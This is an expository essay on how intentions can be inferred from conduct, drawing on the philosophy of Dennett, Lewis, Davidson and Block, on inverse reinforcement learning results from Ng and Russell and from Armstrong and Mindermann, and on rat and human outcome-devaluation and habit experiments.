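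Finally, the answer depends on which results the observer thinks of measuring. If she leaves out the one the mouse is after, the mouse may seem to have no goal. If she counts the mouse's own movements among its possible goals, any perfectly regular behaviour can get the maximum score, because a mouse that always turns left is ideally suited to the goal of turning left. The same is true of a stone and the goal of falling. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring behaviour only against its results, not against the actions themselves. Excluding actions makes sense for a stone, but it also misses people who act for the action's own sake, such as the woman who goes to the well for the walk.

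## What conduct alone cannot settle

A woman who walks to the well every morning may be going for water, for the walk or from habit, and the more an observer sees of her, the better he can usually tell which. Whether seeing everything would be enough depends partly on what an intention is. Philosophers have defended two views. On one, an intention is a hidden state that conduct indicates, as blips on a measuring device indicate electrons, so two people could behave alike in every situation and still intend different things. On the other, an intention is a pattern in the conduct itself, which rules out that possibility. There is a difficulty whichever view is right, because computer scientists have since proved that even an observer who knew what somebody would do in every possible situation could explain it by incompatible accounts of what that person wants.

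### A pattern in what people do

Daniel Dennett uses the term *intentional stance* for treating something as a rational agent and predicting that it will do whatever its beliefs and desires make reasonable. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he counts any object as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour this way.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asked whether the beliefs and intentions we attribute from the intentional stance are really there. His example is a grid of 900 dots showing five black bars, with some dots changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are changed, describing the bars and listing the exceptions is much shorter. As more dots are changed, the list of exceptions grows until describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than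 the full list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

Beliefs and intentions shorten the description of conduct in a similar way. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if you throw a brick at him, but predicting it from the light reaching his eyes and the chemistry of his nerves would be hopeless.

Such patterns can be easy to miss even when nothing is hidden. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid switches on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of trillions of these cells. An observer who didn't know this would see a haze of dots and have to calculate every cell to predict the next state, while one who guessed that it was playing chess could predict a good deal by looking for a good move.

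An observer can discover an intention even if it is not a separate thing behind the behaviour. This is close to Anscombe's view. Dennett quotes her remark that Aristotle's account of practical reasoning describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions", and would be absurd as an account of actual mental processes.

Dennett holds that if two different interpretations of a person predict her behaviour equally well in the long run, no deeper fact makes either of them right about what she really believed and wanted. In his example, Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently, and both predict most of what she does. One day Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, Jones predicts that she won't, and she does. Brown's success doesn't settle which interpretation is right, because Jones can put this mistake down to noise, as Brown has done with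 mistakes about whether she would order the steak or the lobster.

He thinks some interpretations are better than others. Someone who insists that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates in foil, and then needs another story to explain why, is losing the argument. He also concedes that the evidence would shift sharply in Brown's favour in the last moments before the shot. This matters a lot for intentions, because an observer who wants to know what Ella intended when she picked up the gun is asking about those moments, and Jones's good record on her dinners doesn't help with them.

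### Assigning beliefs, desires and meanings together

We can't infer a person's desires from his actions without assuming something about his beliefs. A man who drinks from a glass may want water and think the glass contains it, or he may want to die and think it contains poison. Asking him helps only if we know what his words mean, and we can't learn that without some idea of what he believes. Davidson and David Lewis worked on this problem, which philosophers call *radical interpretation*.

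Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. The facts include Karl's history, the state of his brain and what he would have done in other circumstances, so the interpreter has much more than conduct to go on. But the interpreter starts without any description of Karl's behaviour in terms of his intentions. The interpreter knows the path Karl's fingers take, for example, but has to work out that he is signing a cheque.

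Lewis proposed six principles to connect the physical facts to a mind. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter should credit Karl with the beliefs and desires that the interpreter thinks he ought to have, given Karl's evidence and upbringing. Under the rationalization principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. The other four concern his language. For example, if a certain cry means that a lion is present, Karl should normally want to utter it only when there is one.

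Lewis describes Davidson's method as starting from the sentences a speaker believes, then assigning them meanings that make the speaker's beliefs mostly true. Lewis thought this put too much emphasis on language. He preferred to work out the speaker's beliefs and desires from all of the speaker's behaviour before turning to the meanings of their words.

Davidson thought that if several interpretations fit equally well, the differences between them were harmless, like the difference between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett rejected the comparison because the interpreters Brown and Jones make different predictions about what Ella will do. Lewis accepted some indeterminacy where no interpretation fits perfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he said, in what he called a credo, that if somebody proved that two quite different interpretations could satisfy every known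 constraint perfectly, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, show that the credo asks for a lot. Lewis and Davidson both relied on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory to get from a person's preferences to that person's beliefs and desires. In this theory, however, preferences fix only the *product* of how probable something is and how good it would be. Suppose that a man is waiting for a letter about his job, and that we know which news he would rather hear. These invented figures give two interpretations of him:

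| News | Probability (A) | Value (A) | Probability (B) | Value (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better job | 30% | 2 | 15% | 4 |
| No change | 20% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Dismissal | 50% | −1.2 | 65% | −0.92 |

In each row, probability times value is the same for A and B (apart from rounding). Mixed news also ranks the same on both interpretations. For example, "either a better job or no change" is worth 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 on A and 0.6 / 0.35 = 1.7 on B, and on both he likes this news less than a definite better job and more than a definite "no change". All his preferences are the same, but he thinks a better job is more likely than no change on A and less likely on B.

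Other decision theories can determine what a person believes, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that each requires either preferences more orderly than any real person's or information that an interpreter could not get from the physical facts alone.

### Alike outside, different inside

Lewis gave his interpreter facts about what happens inside Karl's head. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used an imaginary machine to argue that an interpreter would sometimes need such facts.

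The machine's programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, an enormous but finite number. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It continues this way for the rest of the hour. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any intelligence in the replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and seems brilliant because he copies each one's moves against the other.

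Block was writing about intelligence, but his argument seems to carry over to intention. When the machine types "I only wanted to cheer you up", it has only found the next line and isn't expressing an aim of its own. Block claims that some kinds of internal process rule out intelligence, however good the behaviour. He still allows that Martians whose minds work very differently from ours could be as intelligent as us.

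Block discusses a rough estimate that the machine would need to store about 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) finds this reply unconvincing. Physicists don't worry about whether they would call something a magnet if it attracted iron but lacked a magnet's internal structure. If they ever found one, their whole theory would be in trouble, which would matter far more than what to call the object. Dennett says that in the actual world only an intelligent agent will ever pass such a test.

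Dennett also denies that looking up an answer is a sign of mindlessness. A navigator finds his position from printed tables because somebody sensibly did the hard calculations in advance. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake every night preparing witty remarks for every occasion, we might admire him less, but the remarks would still be his and still be funny. Likewise, a huge table of good replies would be the work of an intelligent agent, though we might not know who.

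Dennett mentions dieters who keep away from places with snacks so that they never have to decide whether to eat them. A dieter who spends an evening this way may not be resisting anything at the time, but she is carrying out a plan she made earlier. So behaviour that looks automatic may still be part of a plan, and an observer who watches only that evening will miss the plan.

### What agents know without observation

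Observers have to work out what somebody is doing, but Anscombe held that agents know what they are intentionally doing *without observation*, just as people usually know where their legs are without looking. If the man at the pump had to watch his arm to find out that he was pumping, he would not be pumping intentionally. A person can write on a blackboard with her eyes shut and know what she is writing, though she may have to look to see whether it is legible.

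The claim is more convincing about what a person is trying to do than about whether she is succeeding. In Davidson's example, a man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once, but doubts that the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing that he is. Anscombe's comparison of the shopper's list with the detective's offers a partial answer. If the last sheet is blank, the man should press harder, because the mistake is in what he did, not in what he thought he was doing. But this only addresses cases where he fails, and Davidson's example is a problem because the man can succeed without knowing it.

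If Anscombe is right, a person doesn't infer her own intention from evidence. Other people can, and her testimony is an unusual kind of evidence for them. Someone who describes a stranger's actions may be honest but mistaken because the light was bad. An agent who says what she intends to do can't be mistaken in that way, so an observer mainly has to worry about whether she is sincere.

How strongly a person's stated intention counts as evidence depends on how likely they would be to say the same thing if they had a different intention. Suppose a man who is pumping only because it is his job would say so with probability 0.9, whether to the police or to a trusted friend (all these figures are invented). A poisoner might tell the police the same story with probability 0.8, but the friend with probability only 0.1. The story then has a likelihood ratio of 9 if the man pumping tells it to the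 friend, but if he tells it to the police the ratio is about 1.1 and the story is almost no evidence of his intention.

Anscombe did not think that agents could settle what they intend just by announcing it. A man who learns that the water is poisoned and goes on pumping can't make the poisoning unintended by telling himself that he is only earning his pay. His story also has to fit the facts, and it doesn't if he pumps on a Sunday, when nobody pays him to. But she allowed that such checks can run out, and that only the man himself can then say what he intends.

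Even a sincere agent may not know everything an observer wants to find out. Davidson's woman with the drill, for example, may not know whether her wish for a shelf or her wish to annoy her neighbour caused her to drill.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Inverse planning belongs to a wider field called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Researchers start with an agent's *policy*, which specifies what the agent does in each situation, and look for a *reward function*, which scores each situation or action by how good it is for the agent.

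Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. The agent must never be able to do better by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy. In symbols, for every situation *s* and every action *a*:

Q(*s*, π(*s*)) − Q(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0

Here π(*s*) is the action the policy gives for situation *s*, and Q(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent can expect if it does *a* and then follows the policy (later rewards usually count for less).

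A reward of zero for everything always meets this condition, because every difference is then zero. An agent with that reward has no reason to prefer one action to another, so none of its actions can be a mistake.

Different reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and some of them differ on which actions are means and which are ends. Suppose a woman walks down a lane to the well. One reward function gives her 10 for getting water and nothing for anything else. Another gives her 1 for each step down the lane and −1 for each step back. Her walk is optimal under both. Under the first, every step is a means to getting water, while under the second, she takes each step for its own sake.

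Ng and Russell therefore needed a further rule for choosing a reward function. They looked for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, and added a penalty that, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, favours functions that give rewards in only a few situations. The penalty would favour the hypothesis that the woman wants water, because then only reaching the well is rewarded. This is a sensible guess about most people who walk to wells, but the rule would lead to the same guess about a woman who was out for the walk.

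More varied observations would help. If the lane floods, a woman who wants water will go round by the road, while one who just enjoys the lane has no reason to. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showing that if an agent always acts optimally, and we can watch it in a wide enough range of surroundings, the only ambiguity left is harmless. We couldn't tell whether all the rewards had been doubled, or the same amount added to each, but neither change would affect what the agent prefers.

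### A planner for every reward

People don't always act optimally, because they forget things, misjudge risks and give in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume that an observer must infer both a reward function, R, and a *planner*, *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of a person's rationality and all of her biases. A planner and a reward function together explain her policy, π, if *p*(R) = π.

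Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. Even then, any reward function can explain any policy. To prove this, we only need a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward function is.

Suppose that the woman goes to the well when there is no water in the house and stays at home when a cart has delivered some. Here are four accounts of her:

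| Account | What she wants | How she chooses | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To have water | She picks a good way to get what she wants | (*p*, R) |
| Reversed | To be without water | She picks a good way to get the opposite of what she wants | (−*p*, −R) |
| Fixed rule | Nothing | A rule settles what she does in each situation | (*p*_π, 0) |
| Own sake | To do exactly what she does in each situation | She takes whichever action is most rewarding right now | (*p*_g, R_π) |

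All four accounts predict exactly the same behaviour. In the reversed account, the planner −*p* treats every reward function as if it were its negative. The two reversals cancel out, so −*p*(−R) = *p*(R) = π.

Asking the woman what she wants would not help either, because her answers are part of her policy. On the reversed account, she says she wants water when she does not, because she picks the wrong words just as she picks the wrong actions.

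The fixed-rule account describes something like Block's machine, which has a reply for every occasion and no aim of its own. The earlier calculation about this woman rested on the assumption that a habit would ignore a delivery of water. But a more elaborate fixed rule that included deliveries would predict her staying at home at least as well as a desire for water does.

Preferring simpler accounts does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Any account that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the woman's policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. The fixed-rule and own-sake accounts consist of little more than the policy, so they are about as simple as a fitting account can be. The reversed account adds only a couple of minus signs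 to the ordinary one, so the two are about equally simple.

These results hold for any programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the ordinary account of a human being is much more complex than the fixed-rule and own-sake accounts, because it would have to say exactly how biased the person is in each situation. In one experiment they mention, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But even if this argument is wrong, we still can't use simplicity to choose between the ordinary account and the reversed one. A neighbour who wanted to help the woman would fill in the well if they accepted the reversed account.

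### What would narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing conduct, and that these assumptions go beyond a preference for simplicity.

The assumption that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the reversed account, as would Lewis's rationalization principle. Evolution does not justify the assumption, because an animal that wanted to starve and always did the opposite of what it wanted would eat as well as any other. A better argument comes from what it means to want something. The woman fetches water, looks for more when the well is dry and is upset when she spills it, so she does not "want" to be without water in any familiar sense. Someone who thinks of desires as patterns in behaviour can therefore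 say that the reversed account only restates the ordinary one in misleading words, while someone who thinks of them as hidden states has to treat it as a real but very improbable alternative.

Assuming too much rationality also causes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's errors are often systematic, while many methods treat them as random. Suppose a man misses his train every week because he underestimates how long the walk takes. An observer who expects only random errors may conclude that he wants to miss it. Knowing how other people misjudge walks would help her. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, came to think that he had posed his problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind.

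Observing someone in varied circumstances removes a different ambiguity, between desires that lead to the same behaviour in familiar surroundings. It can show whether the woman wants water or just likes the lane, but it can't rule out the reversed account, which predicts the same behaviour as the ordinary one in all circumstances. However, no real observer knows anybody's whole policy, and most of the hypotheses people argue about predict different behaviour somewhere.

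An observer who can intervene doesn't have to wait for the right circumstances, and can separate causes that usually occur together. If the water cart comes only on rainy days, the observer may never learn from watching alone whether the rain or the cart keeps the woman at home, but she can find out by sending the cart on a dry day. Such experiments still reveal only more of the woman's policy, so they can't rule out the reversed account either.

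Evidence about internal processes can distinguish agents that act alike but reach their decisions differently. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his is even stronger. She calls, which ends the hand. Two opposite desires could explain her call. She may want to win, and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that *he* probably will.

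If Alice were a computer program, we could look at whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when it expects her to win or to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and that the same difficulty would arise with a human brain. (With a human Alice, we could normally tell by watching her play when she knew what Bob was holding.)

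Looking inside would also expose Block's machine, because an observer would find a list of conversations and nothing that works out a reply. But it would not rule out the reversed account without a further assumption. Suppose we open up a robot that fetches water and find that it scores each option and picks the lowest. The score may measure something the robot is trying to minimize, or it may measure how good each option is by the robot's own standards, in which case the robot picks the worst one every time. We have to know what the score stands for to decide between these, and the robot's choices would be the same either way.

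## Experiments that change an outcome to see whether the action continues

For more than forty years, psychologists have used a method called *outcome devaluation* to find out what rats are acting for. They reduce how much a rat wants the food that a lever delivers, then see whether it keeps pressing the lever.

### Spoiling the food

The experimenter first trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat them until it is full or by pairing them with a drug that makes it feel sick. Finally, the rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers pellets.

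Experimenters leave out the food during the test because, if the lever still delivered pellets, even a rat that pressed purely out of habit could get a disgusting pellet and learn to press less. When no pellets come, a rat that presses less must be combining two things it learned separately, that the lever produces these pellets and that these pellets are now disgusting. *Stimulus control of habits* describes rats that had learned to dislike the pellets but still pressed as much as other rats while no pellets came. They pressed less than the others only once the lever delivered pellets again.

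The classic demonstration comes from Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Their rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and got another kind free, whatever they did. The two foods were sugar pellets and grain pellets (Perez and Dickinson, 2019, *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*). Adams and Dickinson then gave every rat an aversion to one of them, which was the earned food in the experimental group and the free food in the control group. Both groups had therefore been ill and gone off a food, and they differed in whether the lever had produced it.

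The experimental group pressed less than the control group when no food came. The result was the same whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or in strict alternation within each session. In a later test, Adams and Dickinson checked that the aversions were about equally strong in the two groups.

### Changing what the action causes

Dickinson calls an action goal-directed if it comes from a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action will cause it. This is close to Davidson's account of acting for a reason, and it suggests two experiments. One changes the desire through devaluation, and the other changes the belief by altering the connection between pressing and food.

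*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual way of doing this, *contingency degradation*. After training, the experimenter starts giving the rat the same food whether or not it presses, and the rat presses less. This resembles the formal test of whether an agent would still act if the result were going to happen anyway. (Free food also makes a rat less hungry, so a careful experimenter would compare it with a rat that gets free food of a different kind.)

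On an *omission schedule*, the action prevents the food from coming. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that pecked at a visual signal because food had always followed it. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked. Without food, the signal lost its attraction and the pigeon stopped pecking. When the food returned, it started pecking again. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

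An observer might well say that the pigeon was pecking to get food. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had suggested that an animal on such a schedule might go on believing that its action works, because it still gets food some of the time. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon got food only when it did not peck, and that getting this food started it pecking again. That is hard to explain if the pigeon was acting on a belief that pecking brings food.

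Results are harder to interpret when an animal's behaviour does not change. An experimenter might make a hungry rat thirsty instead, expecting this to change how much it wants sugar water, and find that it presses for the sugar water just as before. This does not show that the rat has no goal, because Dickinson and Dawson found that the switch to thirst affects pressing only in rats that have already tried the sugar water and the food pellets while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson accept that when an animal fails one of these tests, the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing.

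### How pressing becomes a habit

In 1982 Adams reported that rats became insensitive to devaluation after extended training. At first they pressed the lever for the food, but later they kept pressing it even when they no longer wanted the food. Psychologists have generally taken this as the mark of a habit.

The reward schedule matters as well as the amount of training. On a *ratio* schedule, every press has the same chance of producing food, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much. On an *interval* schedule, food becomes available again only after a delay, so beyond a certain speed, pressing faster produces no more food. The attempts to show an effect of devaluation before 1981 all used interval schedules, and all failed. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues gave rats on the two schedules the same chance of food per press, and only the rats on the ratio schedule pressed less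 after devaluation.

Perez and Dickinson explain this by what a rat can learn from its own pressing. If it gets more food at times when it presses more, it has evidence that pressing causes food. An interval schedule gives it little evidence of this kind. So does long training on any schedule that leads to steady pressing, because a rat that always presses at the same rate can't find out what would happen at a different one. In their model, goal-directed control and habit add up:

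strength of the tendency to press = I × g + h

Here g is the strength of goal-directed control, h is the strength of the habit, and I is 1 if the rat wants the food and 0 if it does not. With invented figures of g = 0.4 and h = 0.3, devaluation reduces the total from 0.7 to 0.3. If long training changes them to g = 0.1 and h = 0.6, devaluation reduces the total only from 0.7 to 0.6. On this model a single press can be partly a means to food and partly a habit, so the rat's behaviour may not justify treating the two as exclusive hypotheses.

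Several later experiments confirmed that long training makes rats insensitive to devaluation, but others did not. Jonkman and colleagues found that rats remained sensitive to devaluation throughout 20 sessions on an interval schedule. Kosaki and Dickinson found that rats trained with two levers that produced different foods remained sensitive, while rats trained with a single lever did not.

Insensitivity to devaluation can also appear before an action has been repeated enough to become a habit. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested groups of 10 or 11 rats after 2, 8 or 16 days of training on an interval schedule. Devaluation affected the rats trained for 8 days, but not those trained for 2 or 16. After only 2 days, the rats may not yet have learned what the lever did.

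*The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* reports that after long training, mice kept pressing a lever for a devalued reward, but devaluation still made them lick less often and check the place where the reward arrived less often. This counts against the explanation that a well-trained animal persists because it hasn't registered that the food is bad.

### Trying to give people habits

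In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues seemed to have produced a habit in the laboratory. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, M&M's and corn chips, each signalled by a different abstract picture on the screen. Some trained for one day and others for three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it, and went back to the keys. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

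de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then tried five times to produce habits by extra training, and failed each time. In one experiment, a white square on the left of the screen warned participants of an unpleasant shock to the left wrist, which they could prevent by pressing a left-hand pedal. A square on the right did the same for the right wrist. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist. Participants cut their responses to that side's signal by 74% on average, and to the other by only 2%, and people with much more practice did not do significantly worse.

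The other experiments used loud noises, coins that became worthless in a "stock market crash", and the snack task, which the researchers ran separately in New York and Amsterdam. The last column below gives the Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio between a model in which training alters the effect of devaluation and one in which it does not.

| What people worked for | Participants | Less training | More training | Did training alter the effect? |
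|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials | 1.8 to 1 against |
| Avoiding noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials | 1.4 to 1 in favour |
| Coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials | 4.0 to 1 against |
| Snacks (New York) | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses | 4.0 to 1 against |
| Snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses | 3.7 to 1 against |

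The ratios in the first two rows are too close to 1 to give much evidence either way. In the noise experiment, the people with the most training and those with the least responded similarly to devaluation. The other three ratios give moderate evidence that training made no difference. But three days may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254 days.

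Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues also repeated the snack experiment, with Gera's group using a brain scanner as in the original. Neither group found an effect of training. But in both studies, most participants, including those with one day of training, did not press less for the snack they were full of. Both groups concluded that the task produces habits so effectively that a single day is enough.

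Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues think these people were still pursuing goals (*The evaluation of devaluation*, 2026). They didn't have to eat what they earned. They might have wanted the snack for later, thought that a good participant earns as much as possible, or preferred pressing a key to doing nothing. If half of the people without a habit would keep pressing for such reasons, continued pressing favours the habit hypothesis by at most 2 to 1.

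To remove these other reasons, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth money. After training, they told the participants that one of the two would now cost them money. Most of the 107 people in the analysis stopped pressing for the costly picture, and extra training again made no difference. Those who kept pressing for it tended to have misunderstood the announcement. The researchers also reanalysed the data from the two snack experiments and found that people were more likely to keep pressing for a snack if eating it had done less to put them off it.

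This is a good reason to doubt that one day at a keyboard creates a habit. But some recent experiments suggest that training can create habits in people. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, people trained on a phone app in their everyday lives, and longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. The people who engaged most with the app tended to stay goal-directed, even though they had more practice and more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports an effect of extra training within a session of about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude about half of the participants in one version and 30% in another.

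Even a genuine failure on a devaluation test can result from either a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, as de Wit and colleagues point out. They think this distinction matters for research on obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one study, patients' failures were related to how well they knew what each response produced, but not to how well they knew which response went with which signal. This suggests that the patients had trouble pursuing goals rather than unusually strong habits.

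### Choices in two steps

A devaluation experiment usually has one test, at the end of a long training session. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which every choice gives some evidence about whether a person is thinking ahead.

*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* explains the task with coloured screens. A participant chooses left or right. Left usually leads to a green screen and right to a yellow one, but sometimes the reverse happens. On the second screen the participant chooses again and may win a reward. The chances of winning drift, so people have to keep learning. In the original version, the first choice led to the usual screen 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time, according to *How Accumulated Real Life Stress Experience and Cognitive Speed Interact*.

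Suppose a woman chooses left, lands on yellow, which left rarely leads to, and wins. If she repeats whichever choice won, she will choose left again. If she uses a model of where each choice usually leads, she will choose right, because right is more likely to lead to yellow. Researchers call the first way of choosing *model-free* and the second *model-based*.

| Last time | Model-free choice | Model-based choice |
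|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, won | Same again | Same again |
| Usual screen, lost | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual screen, won | Same again | Switch |
| Unusual screen, lost | Switch | Same again |

The two strategies differ only in the last two rows. Daw and colleagues found that people's choices reflected both. Researchers often summarise the mixture as a weight from 0 (entirely model-free) to 1 (entirely model-based). In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a study of people with alcohol use disorder, the average weight was 0.63.

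A person who is able to plan may still have a low weight, because planning may bring little reward. Suppose the best option on the yellow screen wins 60% of the time and the best on the green screen wins 40%. Choosing right then wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% of the time, and choosing left wins 46%. Tossing a coin for the first choice wins 50%, so planning adds only four wins in a hundred. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gave people little incentive to plan, and uses data from a newer version that rewards planning more.

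A high weight doesn't prove that a person is planning either, because a simple rule can produce the same choices. Suppose a man always chooses right after winning on yellow or losing on green, and left after winning on green or losing on yellow. His choices will match the model-based column in every row, even if he never works out where they will lead. He might have worked out the rule by thinking ahead on the first day, or picked it up by trial and error over hundreds of rounds. An experimenter could find out whether he is still thinking ahead by announcing that left will now usually lead to yellow. A planner would change his choices at once, while a man following the rule would carry on until he had learned a new one.

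The model-free part of the mixture is also a doubtful measure of habit. De Wit and colleagues describe two studies that compared the two-step task with a devaluation test. People who were more model-based did better after devaluation, as expected, but how model-free they were did not predict their performance. In an exploratory analysis of the phone-app experiment, model-free learning was associated with *goal-directed* behaviour, and model-based learning was associated with neither goal-directed nor habitual behaviour. The two-step task is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether somebody acts from habit.

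### What else could keep an action going

If an action stops when an outcome loses its value, the action depended on that outcome, but the agent may have wanted the outcome only as a means to something else. People in the coin experiment stopped responding for worthless coins, but presumably none of them cared about pictures of coins for their own sake. The two who collected the most would win cinema vouchers.

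If the action continues, there are more possible explanations. Rats run in wheels without any reward, and researchers use this as an animal counterpart of doing something for its own sake. If a rat that likes running also gets food for it, spoiling the food might have little effect on its running, even on the first day, before a habit could have formed.

When people are paid for an activity they enjoy and the payment then stops, they often do it less than they did before they were paid. This drop has been proposed as a sign that they had been doing the activity for its own sake. Dorsel (1985), in *An Animal Model for Overjustification*, looked for the same drop in rats by rewarding them with food for running and then ending the rewards. The rats did not run less than they had before the rewards, so the lack of a drop is poor evidence that an animal was only ever running for food.

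It is more informative to change the other things that an agent might be acting for. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* gives the example of Tom, who drinks a beer after work. If he drinks it to get drunk, he should be willing to have some other drink with the same effect. Suppose that we serve him alcohol-free beer, he knows it, and he drinks it anyway. He may be drinking from habit, because he enjoys beer, or because he likes the company at the bar. The three explanations make different predictions:

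| What we change | Habit | Enjoys beer | Wants company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beer is flat | Drinks it | Leaves it | Drinks it |
| His friends now meet at a café, and he knows it | Goes to the bar | Goes to the bar | Goes to the café |
| He is away from home, with good beer and good company | Less likely to drink | Drinks | Drinks |

Each change singles out one explanation only if Tom has just one reason. If he wants both beer and company, he may put up with flat beer to see his friends. The experimenter would then have to change the beer and the company at once, just as the formal test sometimes requires guaranteeing two results together.

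De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment that combined two of these changes. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale, but the strength of their habit did not predict how much stale popcorn they ate in a meeting room. If they had been eating it out of hunger or politeness, the room should not have mattered so much.

Time pressure helps distinguish a habit from a hidden goal, because a person can usually stop a habitual response if she has a moment to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which the same people responded habitually when they had to answer very quickly and according to their goals when they had longer to prepare. Someone pressing the key because she wanted a snack for later would have no reason to stop when she had more time.

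## Experiments on how observers judge what others intend

Experimenters can spoil a rat's food or disconnect a shock, but most people judge each other's intentions just by watching. Psychologists study these judgments by staging an action and recording what observers expect, what they copy, or what they say about it. These studies show what people treat as evidence of an intention. They are much weaker evidence that people judge correctly, because the agent is usually a cartoon or an actor whose only intention is the one the experimenter had in mind.

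### Infants and wasted effort

Babies tend to look longer at events they didn't expect. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) used this tendency to test whether one-year-olds expect others to act efficiently. The infants watched an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a large one, until they lost interest. The barrier was then removed, and the small circle either went straight to the large one or made the same jump as before.

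The infants looked longer at the pointless jump, even though they had already been watching that jump and the straight path was new. A control group, who had never seen a barrier, showed no such difference. Gergely and colleagues concluded that one-year-olds can identify an agent's goal and predict the most sensible way for it to get there when circumstances change. Inverse planning also assumes that agents prefer routes that take less effort. Infants also seem able to work backwards from an action to its circumstances. Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, report that infants can infer a barrier that would make sense of an action.

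It is less clear that the infants thought the circle *wanted* anything. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), which draws on the same line of experiments with nine-month-olds, gives two answers to why the chicken crossed the road, "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side". The paper argues that infants begin with explanations like the first, which mention a goal and the surroundings but no state of mind, and add wants and beliefs later. Thompson drew a similar distinction between "I'm making an omelette" and "I want to make an omelette". An infant with only the simpler kind of explanation could make sense of a man who climbs over a wall, but not of one who takes a detour because he wrongly believes there is a wall.

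Looking time is also a crude measure, since a baby may stare at something just because it looks different. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, a meta-analysis of 76 published and unpublished studies, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) found that visual and conceptual novelty independently affect how long infants look. The barrier experiment is less vulnerable to this problem than most, because the movement that made less sense was the one the infants had seen before.

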